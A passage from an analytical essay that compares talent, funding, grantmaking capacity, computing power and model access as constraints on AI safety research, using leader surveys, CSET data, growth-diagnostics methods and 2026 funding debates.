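| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, middle 80% of answers | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
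| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, middle 80% of answers | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

The junior figures are less startling when spread over three years. The 2018 median is $150,000 a year, which is twice the pay of someone who earns $75,000, or three times if the respondents had already subtracted the salary from their answers. The senior median is $1 million a year, many times what a charity normally pays.

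80,000 Hours describes the answers in the two years as very similar, which is fair for the averages, but the senior median tripled. With so few respondents and such widely spread answers, a slightly different group could explain the increase. The new wording could also explain it, since losing a trained employee is more disruptive than never having hired one.

Answers to other questions also suggested that people were scarcer than money. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents in 2018 rated their organisations' talent constraints at 2.8 and funding constraints at 1.5. In 2017, the median respondent expected to do 28% more good with twice the funding and 40% more with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. These percentages don't include the cost of doubling the pool. 80,000 Hours also doesn't report asking about doubling both, so we can't use the test for strong complements.

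The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, ran a further survey with 80,000 Hours in 2019. They invited 56 people, and 33 responded. The published results give ratings rather than dollar values for hires, and the ratings for talent and funding had barely changed. Apart from talent and funding, the constraints that respondents mentioned most often in their comments were management and the capacity to absorb new staff. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. MATS's interviews with hiring managers found the same six years later.

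### Why the dollar figures were so high

Soon after the 2018 results came out, people asked why these organisations grew slowly and turned away applicants who looked qualified if a junior hire was worth several times their salary. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) that the leaders had valued people already working for them, and that the next hire would be worth less because of the costs and risks of hiring.

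The difference can be large. Suppose a good junior is worth $450,000 over three years after subtracting pay, but only half of new recruits turn out good and the rest add nothing. If finding and training each recruit takes senior time worth $150,000, the next hire has an expected value of only $75,000. The person who wrote the survey question later said in the comments that the framing was "probably a mistake".

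The value of a typical hire also differs from the value of one more applicant, who may only replace somebody almost as good. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) describes three candidates whose work would be worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year. Each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time, so their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate produces only 36% more than the second but has five times the net value. A leader could be very reluctant to lose the first and still have little reason to hire the other two.

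Money has the same problem, because a large sum usually does less good per dollar than a small one. Suppose an employee adds 1 unit of value, an organisation's first extra $500,000 adds 0.8, and each further $1 million adds only 0.1. The organisation would need $2.5 million to make up for losing the employee. If every dollar did as much good as those in the first $500,000, it would need only $625,000. The lower figure is the right one for someone deciding whether to take the job or donate $50,000 a year.

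Leaders may also have forgotten that they could pass spare money on to another group. 80,000 Hours suspects that some of them placed little value on extra money because they could raise it whenever they wanted. If so, their answers are a reason for donors to give elsewhere, but little help in judging whether a job at one of these organisations does more good than a donation to a poorer one.

Another possible error is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a recently seen number. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some of the leaders who answered in 2018 may have read the 2017 results, but still said that the similar results gave it more confidence in the first survey. A second survey of largely the same organisations would be weak confirmation even without anchoring, and it adds very little if respondents remembered the earlier figures. A future survey could test for anchoring by first offering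 half the respondents $200,000 and the other half $2 million, then asking everyone for their own figure. If the second group's figures were much higher, the opening offer must have influenced them.

Respondents can also benefit from their answers. A leader who says that recent hires are worth millions is praising the organisation and its hiring. 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take such jobs, ran the survey and supplied three of the respondents each year. But leaders also have a reason to give low figures, since a charity that values its staff at millions of dollars is telling donors that their money achieves comparatively little. 80,000 Hours thinks mistakes probably made the figures too high overall. Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than to think of everything $3 million could buy.

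By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising people not to rely on the figures when choosing a career. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers a leader one of two gifts. One is a new applicant whose lead over the next-best candidate is as large as the last hire's seemed when they were hired. The other is a sum of money for any organisations the leader chooses. This version asks about a future hire, compares that hire with the runner-up and lets the money go wherever it would do most good. However, it takes so long to explain that people might answer it less reliably.

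### A newer survey with separate questions

The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* separates some of these issues. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a meeting for leaders of groups that support the effective altruism community. It asked how much money would compensate them for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much for leaving the post empty. It also asked how much money the whole community would need in place of one more person with the potential of a typical hire.

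| | Junior, average answer | Senior, average answer |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| First choice instead of an empty post | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| One more such person in the community | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

The first row is the most relevant to someone with a job offer, because the organisation would usually hire somebody else if they declined. The third row is relevant to programmes that bring in people who would otherwise have done unrelated work. Its figure is much higher, partly because it covers a whole career. Quoting it to a job applicant would overstate the value of accepting the offer by a factor of more than 15.

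The survey also helps explain why organisations reject people who could do the work. The median respondent valued hiring their second choice for a junior post at $95,000 more than leaving it empty, which Rethink Priorities says may be about what a hire costs. If respondents did not subtract that cost from their answers, many organisations would gain almost nothing by hiring their second choice.

Extra money still seems to have been useful to these groups. They reported that they could use another $86 million over the following year before their spending became less than half as cost-effective, and the median group could use $5 million. Groups have a reason to give large figures, but taken at face value, these answers make it harder to attribute the high values for staff to a surplus of money.

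The new questions didn't specify how long the post would stay empty, so we can't convert the answers into multiples of a yearly salary. Respondents also had only 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several found the questions too hard. One suggested asking about the same trade-off in several ways and checking whether the answers agreed. One of the researchers replied that for years different wordings had produced very high values, so if the values were misleading, the more likely cause was that respondents wanted to give an acceptable answer.

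These 25 people mostly led community groups, so their answers are only indirect evidence about AI safety laboratories. A more recent survey, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), reports that AI safety organisations have most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The published results don't compare any of these with money.

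### People or computing power

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. It ran the survey mainly in June 2022 and published its report in 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities. CSET had listed about 31,000 researchers, so if it invited all of them, fewer than 2% responded.

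The most useful question was what researchers would buy first if the budget for their current or latest project doubled. Fifty-two percent would hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would buy more or better computing power, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Because respondents chose how to spend extra money, their answers should reflect both what each input would add and what it costs. But the answers don't show how strongly respondents preferred their first choice to their second. Some of those who would hire first may have wanted computing power almost as much.

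Gelles and colleagues report that 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. These ratings are evidence about importance rather than scarcity. Researchers may also be inclined to credit people like themselves. *The AI innovation race*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that CSET itself warned about self-interest in the answers.

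Answers about past decisions were more mixed. Researchers had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available people than for lack of computing power, and 43% had never rejected one for that last reason. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing power. A shortage of computing power therefore seems to have changed projects more often than it stopped them, as we would expect if researchers could partly make up for it with a different design.

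In a summary of its report, CSET says that researchers who used the most computing power worried more about running short of it and more often made it their first purchase. University and company researchers differed surprisingly little in how many hours of chip time they used and how much they worried.

This matters because the kind of research people do has changed since 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey. Musser, the report's lead author, called the best-known language models "important but anomalous" in an article arguing for more attention to talent. Much of AI safety research is now about such models, so the heavy users in the 2022 sample may be a better guide to the field than the average respondent.

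Suppose that 20% of light users and 50% of heavy users would spend extra money on computing power first. If heavy users go from 10% of researchers to 60%, the overall share rises from 23% to 38%, even if neither group changes its mind. Spending at AI companies has also moved towards computing power, according to Whitfill and Wu's data up to 2024. In 2022, by contrast, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that computing power had driven the previous decade's progress, but only 40% strongly agreed it would drive the next decade's.

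The supply of computing has changed too, because the US government now gives researchers shared computing through a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. CSET estimates that the pilot's first six systems had a combined capacity equal to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Access to the pilot could offset some of the growth in the computing that a university group's experiments require. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence against assuming that every AI researcher is short of computing power, but it isn't enough to determine which input a safety group should buy in 2026.

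### The February 2026 summit

The most recent survey of leaders comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. In February 2026, its organisers surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 50% chance that AI able to do more than 90% of jobs would exist by 2033.

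The report on the survey states that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. This statement comes from a summary of memos that attendees wrote for the event, not from a survey question, though some people cite it as a survey result. The summary lists it as an area of broad consensus but doesn't give how many memos supported it or what kinds of talent the attendees meant. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the report, and the organisers checked its claims.

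The survey asked which risks and types of work should get more or less of the community's resources. For example, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to the risk that people could use AI to seize power. When they chose up to three types of work that most needed significantly more resources, technical safety research came tenth out of 14. But "resources" could mean either people or money, so these answers can't show which is scarcer.

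One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them memos by prominent members of the same group, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field agree on. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed groups that see the problem differently, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and doubted that most attendees were leading thinkers.

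An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser added that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably completed the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought the critic had exaggerated it.

This defends the survey reasonably well, but the statement about talent less well. Even if attendees answered the survey before reading the memos, they may have read one another's memos before writing their own, so the agreement among the memos could come partly from a few influential people. Attendees who run organisations also spend much of their time trying to hire, and those who depend on donors have a reason not to say that money is plentiful. To find out how strongly attendees believe that talent is scarcer, the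 organisers would have to ask each of them how much money they would give up for one more person with a particular skill.

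## Combining the signals: a diagnosis of AI safety in 2026

Development economists have long had to combine conflicting signals. A poor country may have bad roads, weak schools and costly credit, and its government can't fix everything at once. *Growth diagnostics* is a method for finding which problem most holds back the economy. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed it in *Growth Diagnostics* after 15 years in which the same standard reforms had worked well in some countries and badly in others.

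### How growth diagnostics works

The method ranks a country's problems by their Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much people would gain if the government eased each problem slightly. A problem that looks severe can have a small multiplier. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. The tax does little harm if the country makes hardly any aircraft.

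Nobody can calculate the multipliers for a whole economy, so Hausmann and colleagues use a decision tree. The analyst starts from low investment and growth, then checks whether finance costs too much or investments earn too little. If finance is costly, the country may have poor access to foreign lenders, too little saving at home, or banks that are bad at turning savings into loans. If investments earn too little, the country may lack something they need, such as skilled workers or roads, or investors may expect taxes, corruption or a financial crisis to take their profits. At each fork, the analyst looks for evidence that rules out one branch.

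El Salvador shows why the tree is useful. The country carried out broad reforms in the 1990s, but its growth slowed after 1996. It saved and invested little, and so did Brazil, but for different reasons. Brazil was short of savings, and its real overnight interest rate was over 30% in 1998. El Salvador was short of investments worth making, so advice to save more would not have addressed its problem. It had some of the lowest interest rates in Latin America, and its banks were lending spare money to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost as much and total investment hardly changed.

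The same tree applies to a research field. A field may produce little because money is hard to get or because few projects are worth funding. If money is hard to get, donors may be giving too little, or there may be too few grantmakers to turn donations into grants, just as an economy's banks may fail to turn savings into loans. If few projects are worth funding, the field may lack supervisors, computing power or well-posed questions.

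### The four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later gave guidance on applying the method. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapts the method's four tests to find out whether a lack of skills limits a country's growth. The table translates these tests to research.

| If an input is the binding constraint | In a country | In a research field | How the test can mislead |
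|---|---|---|---|
| Its shadow price is high | Firms pay a lot for loans or skilled workers | Groups would give up a lot for one more supervisor | Pay caps and fixed prices hide scarcity |
| Output responds when there is more of it | Investment rises when savings do | A group produces more after it gains a supervisor | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| People go to trouble to avoid needing it | Firms buy generators because the power keeps failing | Groups hire only people who need little supervision | A cheap way around a shortage makes the shortage less important |
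| Those who need it least do best | Firms that use little electricity thrive | Projects that need little supervision thrive | Funders may prefer those projects for other reasons |

In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn quotes Ricardo Hausmann's illustration of the last test. Of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there.

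Rodrik used the same image to question surveys that ask successful firms about their main problems, since those firms may be the ones that have learned to live without the scarce input. Hahn replied that a camel would probably still worry about water, but added that the limits on existing firms may differ from those that stop new firms from appearing. Surveys of AI safety leaders have this weakness because they reach people who already run organisations, so they could easily miss a shortage of founders.

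The price test can also fail. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, reviewed 55 growth diagnostics studies. More than 40% identified electricity as a binding constraint, but high electricity prices were not a reliable sign of this constraint. Many governments subsidise electricity, so a country can have low prices despite frequent power cuts.

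In *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach* (2008), Asian Development Bank economists Felipe and Usui warned more broadly against applying the method indiscriminately. According to McCulloch and Zileviciute, their objections included that good signals are hard to find and that the branches of the tree aren't independent. In research, for instance, a shortage of supervisors also weakens proposals, so it can look like a shortage of good ideas.

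Rodrik accepts that analysts can never be sure they have found the right constraint, but argues that the method still improves the argument because anyone who recommends a policy has to name the constraint it would relax and give evidence for it. This defence is fair but modest, since two people can use the same tree and still disagree. They should at least be able to say which evidence would settle the matter.

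### Reading several signals together

Santos and Hani learn more from graduates' pay by also looking at their unemployment. If graduates earn much more than other workers and few are unemployed, the country probably has too few graduates. If they earn little more and many are unemployed, it probably has more than employers want. If pay and unemployment are both high, that suggests many graduates lack the right skills or something is keeping them out of the right jobs.

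The signals from a research field can be combined in the same way.

| Signals that appear together | Diagnosis they support | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a skill rises faster than in similar jobs, posts stay open, and few people with the skill are looking for work | Too few people with that skill | Does higher pay attract people from outside the field? |
| Groups have spare money and good junior applicants, but open few junior posts | Too little supervision or management | Does one more supervisor lead to several junior hires? |
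| Funders spend everything, and strong projects just below the cut-off don't go ahead | Too little money | Does a larger budget pay for work of similar quality? |
| Funders have money left, and strong proposals wait months for a decision | Too few grantmakers | Do extra grantmakers find more projects above the funding bar? |
| Funders have money left, decisions are quick, and the rejected proposals are much weaker | Too few founders or good research ideas | Can funders recruit people to start good projects? |
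| Posts stay open, and rejected applicants do good work elsewhere | Poor selection or matching | Do applicants chosen by lottery do as well as the others? |
| Groups with enough staff cancel or shrink their experiments | Too little computing power, or no access to the right models | Would money solve the problem? |
| Applicants, vacancies, unspent money and underfunded groups all exist at once | Several different shortages | Which organisations does each signal come from? |

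The last pattern can easily arise, even though it looks contradictory. Suppose a field has one funder, with $5 million left over, and two research groups, Elm and Oak. Elm has the money for a head of operations but can't find one. Oak has eight good applicants and two supervisors with free time, but its request for $1.6 million has waited six months because the funder's staff are busy.

The field therefore has a vacancy, applicants, unspent money and an underfunded group. Another $1 million for the funder would achieve nothing. One more grantmaker could create eight jobs at Oak, and so could a private donor who gave Oak the $1.6 million directly, but neither would help Elm.

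AI safety shows all four signals. Fellowships turn away most applicants, senior positions stay unfilled, the largest funder has money it can't yet allocate, and some good groups want more funding.

### Idle money and underfunded groups

In May 2026, Scott Alexander asked Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) how money could go unspent while good groups wanted more. Alexander named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as such groups. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two and gives away millions of dollars on their advice. He reasoned that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't.

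Muehlhauser's explanations for the funding gaps imply different shortages. If a group wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, it is short of money from other donors. If a group's extra projects would do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's funding bar, better projects are scarce. If a group is waiting to be assessed, grantmakers are scarce. Muehlhauser also suggested that Alexander's information might be out of date because Coefficient Giving had just approved a large grant, in which case there is no shortage.

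Only the queue explanation supports Muehlhauser's call for more grantmakers. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind. A third suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and would help the Fund find good groups stuck in the queue.

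Muehlhauser answered that temporary assessors mostly judge unsolicited applications. New staff on Muehlhauser's team would probably spend most of their time deciding which projects the field lacks and finding people to start them, which takes longer and requires more knowledge of the field.

Aaron Scher, commenting in July, thought this was the crux. His impression was that AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so it wasn't obvious that a funder needed more staff. El Salvador had a similar problem, because better banks would not have given it more investments worth making. More grantmakers would help only if they can create good projects as well as choose between existing ones, and Scher had not seen enough evidence that they can.

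One of Coefficient Giving's decisions partly supports Scher. It closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time searching for founders, even though, as Muehlhauser acknowledges, this takes far more staff time per dollar. If many excellent proposals had been waiting, assessing them would have been a quicker way to do good. Muehlhauser would have liked to do both, so staff time was scarce too. The most likely explanation is that grantmakers and good projects both limit what Coefficient Giving can do, and that grantmakers can partly make up for a shortage of projects by looking for founders.

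Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, also looks like an attempt to get around a shortage of founders. By the third test, this is evidence that the shortage is real.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

Hiring for grantmaking roles also shows the strange combination of many applicants and unfilled jobs. Muehlhauser wrote in his post that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. In June, a commenter quoted a rejection email for the same roles, which said that more than 1,500 people had applied.

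Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving often ends a hiring round with too few people above its bar. Some recent graduates had done well as grantmakers, but the team could take on only so many without more experienced managers. Several readers doubted that saving managers' time could justify leaving millions of dollars idle.

Hiring a weaker candidate could help, but only under some assumptions. Suppose the candidate would direct $30 million in the first year to grants worth 70% as much per dollar as usual, which is equivalent to $21 million of ordinary grants. If training them took a fifth of the time of a manager who would otherwise have directed $100 million, the manager would direct $20 million less, and the funder would gain the equivalent of only $1 million that year. If training took a tenth of the manager's time, the gain would be $11 million. The new hire would probably also need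 less help in the second year, which strengthens the case for hiring.

Marcus Abramovitch objected on different grounds, arguing that each grantmaker has few organisations to assess. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and about 50 are full-time grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each grantmaker. With about ten people in a typical organisation, that is only three organisations each. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing a grant to a well-known group should be quick. Another reader thought 28 was low compared with fields such as space technology, where assessors have to read specialised 75-page applications.

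A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the better comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, because on some views that group could include nearly everyone. Abramovitch added that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects.

The ratio is a good reason to ask how grantmakers spend their time. But it measures their average workload, so it can't show the value of another grantmaker, which depends on what that person would find to fund. The head count is also hard to reconcile with the funding. If the funders on Manifund's list give away about $1.85 billion in 2026, as they expected, that is $37 million per grantmaker and $1.3 million for each of the 1,400 workers. Either the field has many more people than that, or much of the money is for later years, computing power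 and people who have yet to join.

### What happened when the staff tripled

The second test asks whether output rises when there is more of the scarce input. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team provides the best available example. According to *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), the team's headcount tripled in about a year, while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The elasticity of grants with respect to staff is then

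ln(140/40) / ln(3) = 1.25 / 1.10 ≈ 1.1

so grants grew slightly more than in proportion to staff.

This is roughly what we would expect if staff time had been the limit. If the budget had been fixed and fully spent, a larger team would have distributed the same amount of money, and the elasticity would have been close to zero. If good projects had been the limit, the additional grants should have been noticeably worse, but Jake Mendel, who works on the team, reports that they thought impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

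A prediction from 2023 adds a little support. *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), written by the team's leader at the time, estimated that the team had recommended about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 up to that point. It said that with more staff this "could pretty readily double or more". A prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards, although both posts were advertising jobs on the team.

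But Coefficient Giving had also decided that technical research was becoming more useful, so it was willing to spend more. It ran a large call for proposals, and more researchers wanted funding as interest in AI grew. Larger budgets and higher demand would have increased grants even with the same staff. They would also have been good reasons to hire, so staff and grants could have risen together without one causing the other.

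The team's earlier history shows that this is possible. Cotra notes that grant totals in 2022 and 2023 were considerably higher than in the previous several years, even though fewer staff were working in the area.

The estimate of 1.1 is also imprecise. Alexander Berger put the 2024 total at roughly $50 million, which would reduce the elasticity to 0.94. If the team grew steadily through the year, it averaged only about twice its original size, and the elasticity would be 1.8. Each person would then have been directing far more money than before, which suggests larger budgets or larger grants. The team had only three people investigating grants at the end of 2025, so one unusually productive person could also have changed the estimate a lot.

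In 2026, Coefficient Giving reduced the grantmaker time it needs for each dollar it grants. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It also makes larger grants. The largest, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, is more than the roughly $140 million that the technical team gave away in 2025. Dollars per grantmaker can therefore rise quickly without anyone assessing more projects. If the quality of its grants has held up, Coefficient Giving could have made these changes earlier, and it caused part of the shortage of grantmaker time itself.

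The amount granted isn't the amount of research produced, either. Some of the extra money may have gone into higher pay, and some will fund work in later years. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, so part of the grant pays for work that he and any other experienced recruits would otherwise have done elsewhere.

Grantmakers sometimes bring about work that would not have happened otherwise. Mendel describes the researcher Jason Gross asking for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, which works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to try this without the grant. This is a single success that a recruiter chose to describe, so it shows that active grantmaking can work but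 not how often it does.

Coefficient Giving could learn more by assigning its next few grantmakers at random among several neglected research areas. After two years, it could compare the work from the areas that received a grantmaker with the work from those that had not yet received one.

### Computing power

Computing power and access to the best models are separate advantages, though people often treat them as one because AI companies have the most of both. Anyone with money can rent computing power, but a company that keeps a model to itself decides who can study it. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it wrote that research needing both computing power and the best models is often difficult for independent researchers.

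*What research commons can learn from UBI*, a 2026 forum post, argues that serious AI safety research is short of specific resources such as chips, datasets and models, rather than funding. This may well be right for models, but a lasting shortage of chips is usually a shortage of money, or of someone to approve the spending.

University researchers have little computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports a survey from April 2024 in which the typical academic could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for days at a time. About 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud provider. The survey circulated by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, so people unhappy with their computing power may have been more likely to answer.

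Running experiments for longer can make up for some of the missing chips. An experiment that takes 64 GPUs one day takes four GPUs about 16 days, if the model fits on them. The largest models don't fit, and the fourth test shows that the work needing the most computing power has moved out of the places that have the least. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from universities. Companies also have products to sell, so they would probably build most of the large models even if universities had more chips.

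It is less clear how much research would improve with more computing power. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) disputes that link for papers at leading language-processing conferences. Neither comparison shows what the same group would gain from more chips, because well-known groups tend to attract both computing power and citations.

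Academics don't seem to be leaving their jobs over a lack of computing power. In CSET's 2022 survey, they were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for computing power was growing faster than their access to it, but most did not name it as a major reason they might move to industry.

Computing power may well be the scarcest input for a university group, and a grant can fix that. The nonprofits that Coefficient Giving already supports should rarely be limited by computing power for long, because their main funder is encouraging them to ask for more of it. That encouragement also suggests that some groups had been asking for too little.

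### Access to companies' models

Most outsiders can only send text to a model and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that answering some safety questions requires access to the model's internal workings, while others require its training data, permission to retrain it, or a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. Developers decide who gets this deeper access, and outsiders rarely do. The exceptions include tests by the American and British government institutes, and pilots with the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research.

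Access to models proved insecure in 2026. In June, temporary American export restrictions cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test the model before its release, though the two had worked together before. More funding could not have given the institute that access.

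Economists call this *rationing*, where the seller chooses who gets the good instead of raising the price until demand falls. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the same practice in computer security, where the two companies decide who can use their most capable tools. They have a good reason to be selective, because the tools can also help attackers. But because access is rationed, we can't infer its value to safety research from its price.

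*Model access for third parties*, a 2026 forum post, argues that giving outside groups the same models as company staff might be better than making those groups ten times larger. It expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and suggests that the advantage of company staff could grow from twofold to 60-fold as AI does more of the research. These figures are guesses about very rapid progress, and the post says that outsiders' access in mid-2026 was not far from equal. The post is therefore a better argument for securing access in advance than for calling access the field's main shortage today.

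Some safety research groups are already having trouble with the safeguards on AI models. In the discussion of *Model access for third parties*, one participant had not seen outside safety researchers complain that models refused to help with their work. Another replied that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for their research on controlling untrustworthy models. Someone at METR added that always working under one recent model's safeguards would seriously harm METR's ability to measure how well AI can do AI research.

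How much this matters depends on the research question. Researchers can download many capable models and freely study their internal workings. That is enough for much of the research on training methods and interpretability, but not for finding out whether a company's newest model is safe to release.

### A provisional ranking

The table lists the input that would probably add the most per dollar, or per unit of effort where money can't buy it. High confidence means roughly an 80% chance that the choice is right, moderate about 65%, and low 50% or less.

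| Type of work or organisation | Scarcest input | Next scarcest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established technical nonprofits | People who can lead and supervise research | Senior operations staff | High |
| Large philanthropic funders | Experienced grantmakers | Founders and strong projects | Moderate to high |
| Outside testing of the newest models | Access to the models | Experienced evaluators | Moderate |
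| New organisations | Founders | Grantmakers' time | Moderate |
| University research on large models | Computing power, or money to rent it | Access to company models | Moderate |
| Lobbying and political advocacy | Money without legal restrictions | People who know Washington or Brussels | Low to moderate |
| Small grants to individuals | Money | Assessors' time | Low |
| Safety teams at AI companies | Permission to hire | Computing power | Low |

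The case for a shortage of supervisors is the strongest, because the unfilled senior posts, the preference for juniors who need little help and the hiring managers' accounts all support it. The memos from the February 2026 summit add less, since their summary doesn't specify what kind of talent they mean. The staffing episode and Coefficient Giving's statements both suggest a shortage of grantmakers, but most of the evidence comes from people who were recruiting.

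AI companies have published far less about how they divide staff and chips among their teams than nonprofits have about their hiring and funding, so the last row is little more than a guess. MATS found that headcount limits held back some larger organisations, but its interviewees may not have been describing AI companies.

Junior researchers aren't in the table, but more of them would still help if they could soon supervise others, start organisations or work with little guidance. Money is the scarcest input only in the parts of the field that the largest funder can't support or hasn't had time to assess, so a donor who knows a small group well can still achieve a lot.

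The ranking could change within a year. The 2005 paper by Hausmann and colleagues describes how the Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions became the binding constraint and a banking crisis ended the boom. If Coefficient Giving hires all the grantmakers it wants and money from Anthropic's listing arrives, many more groups will compete for the same few supervisors.

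## Where the economic framework does not fit research

The framework fits the bakery almost perfectly because the loaves are alike and have a price, hours of oven time are interchangeable, and one baker decides how to use all the inputs. A research field differs on each of these points, though some of the differences matter less than they seem to.

### Output without a price

Findings about AI safety have no market price, so nobody knows what another finding is worth in dollars. We can still compare two inputs without knowing that. In the earlier field with 100 seniors, one more senior adds 1.33 to output and another $1 million adds 3.33, so a senior is worth $0.4 million. If we scored every project ten times as high, the figures would be 13.3 and 33.3, and the senior would still be worth $0.4 million.

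The same is true if each extra project matters less than the last. When value is a function f(Y) of output, the slope f′(Y) multiplies both figures and cancels when we divide one by the other. A donor needs a common unit to choose between AI safety and malaria nets, but not to choose between a supervisor and a computing budget.

However, this works only if both inputs serve the same aim. Suppose another supervisor would lead to three more projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models compute their answers, and another $1 million would pay for two more projects on controlling models that may not be trustworthy. A donor who values the two kinds of project equally should be willing to pay up to $1.5 million for the supervisor. A donor who thinks an interpretability project is worth a fifth as much as a control project should pay only up to $0.3 million. Their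 limits differ fivefold because they value the projects differently, even if they agree on every fact about the field.

In the discussion under Braun (2026), *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a commenter posting as Buck thought that mechanistic interpretability had probably been pretty bad for the field, because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Research can be bad for a field in this sense even if it has some value. If an interpretability project is worth 1, an extra researcher working on it is a loss of 2 if they would otherwise have done a project worth 3, but a gain of 1 if they would otherwise have left the field.

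In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorted the projects of four fellowships by theme to see where the field is putting its effort. Such a count can't settle which research helps most, because it shows what mentors want to supervise, which may have little to do with how much the work helps.

Other research could do harm. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines, 2026) points out that the skills that let an AI model find and fix security flaws can also help attackers exploit them. Suppose another researcher adds 3 units of defence and 2 of attack, while another $1 million adds 1.5 of defence and 1 of attack. If a unit of attack does as much harm as a unit of defence does good, the net gains are 1 and 0.5, so the researcher is worth $2 million. If a unit of attack does twice as much harm, the net effects are −1 and −0.5. The ratio is still 2,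 even though either addition would now do more harm than good.

Anyone using the ratio should therefore first check that both inputs do some good. It is then safest to compare inputs within one kind of research, among people who agree on its aim. This gives a separate answer for each kind of research but doesn't show which kind deserves more resources. Researchers can sometimes also reduce the disagreement. Thinking Machines suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks, mostly help defenders. It offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects, including tests of whether training can improve defensive skills more than offensive ones.

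### What "one more researcher" means

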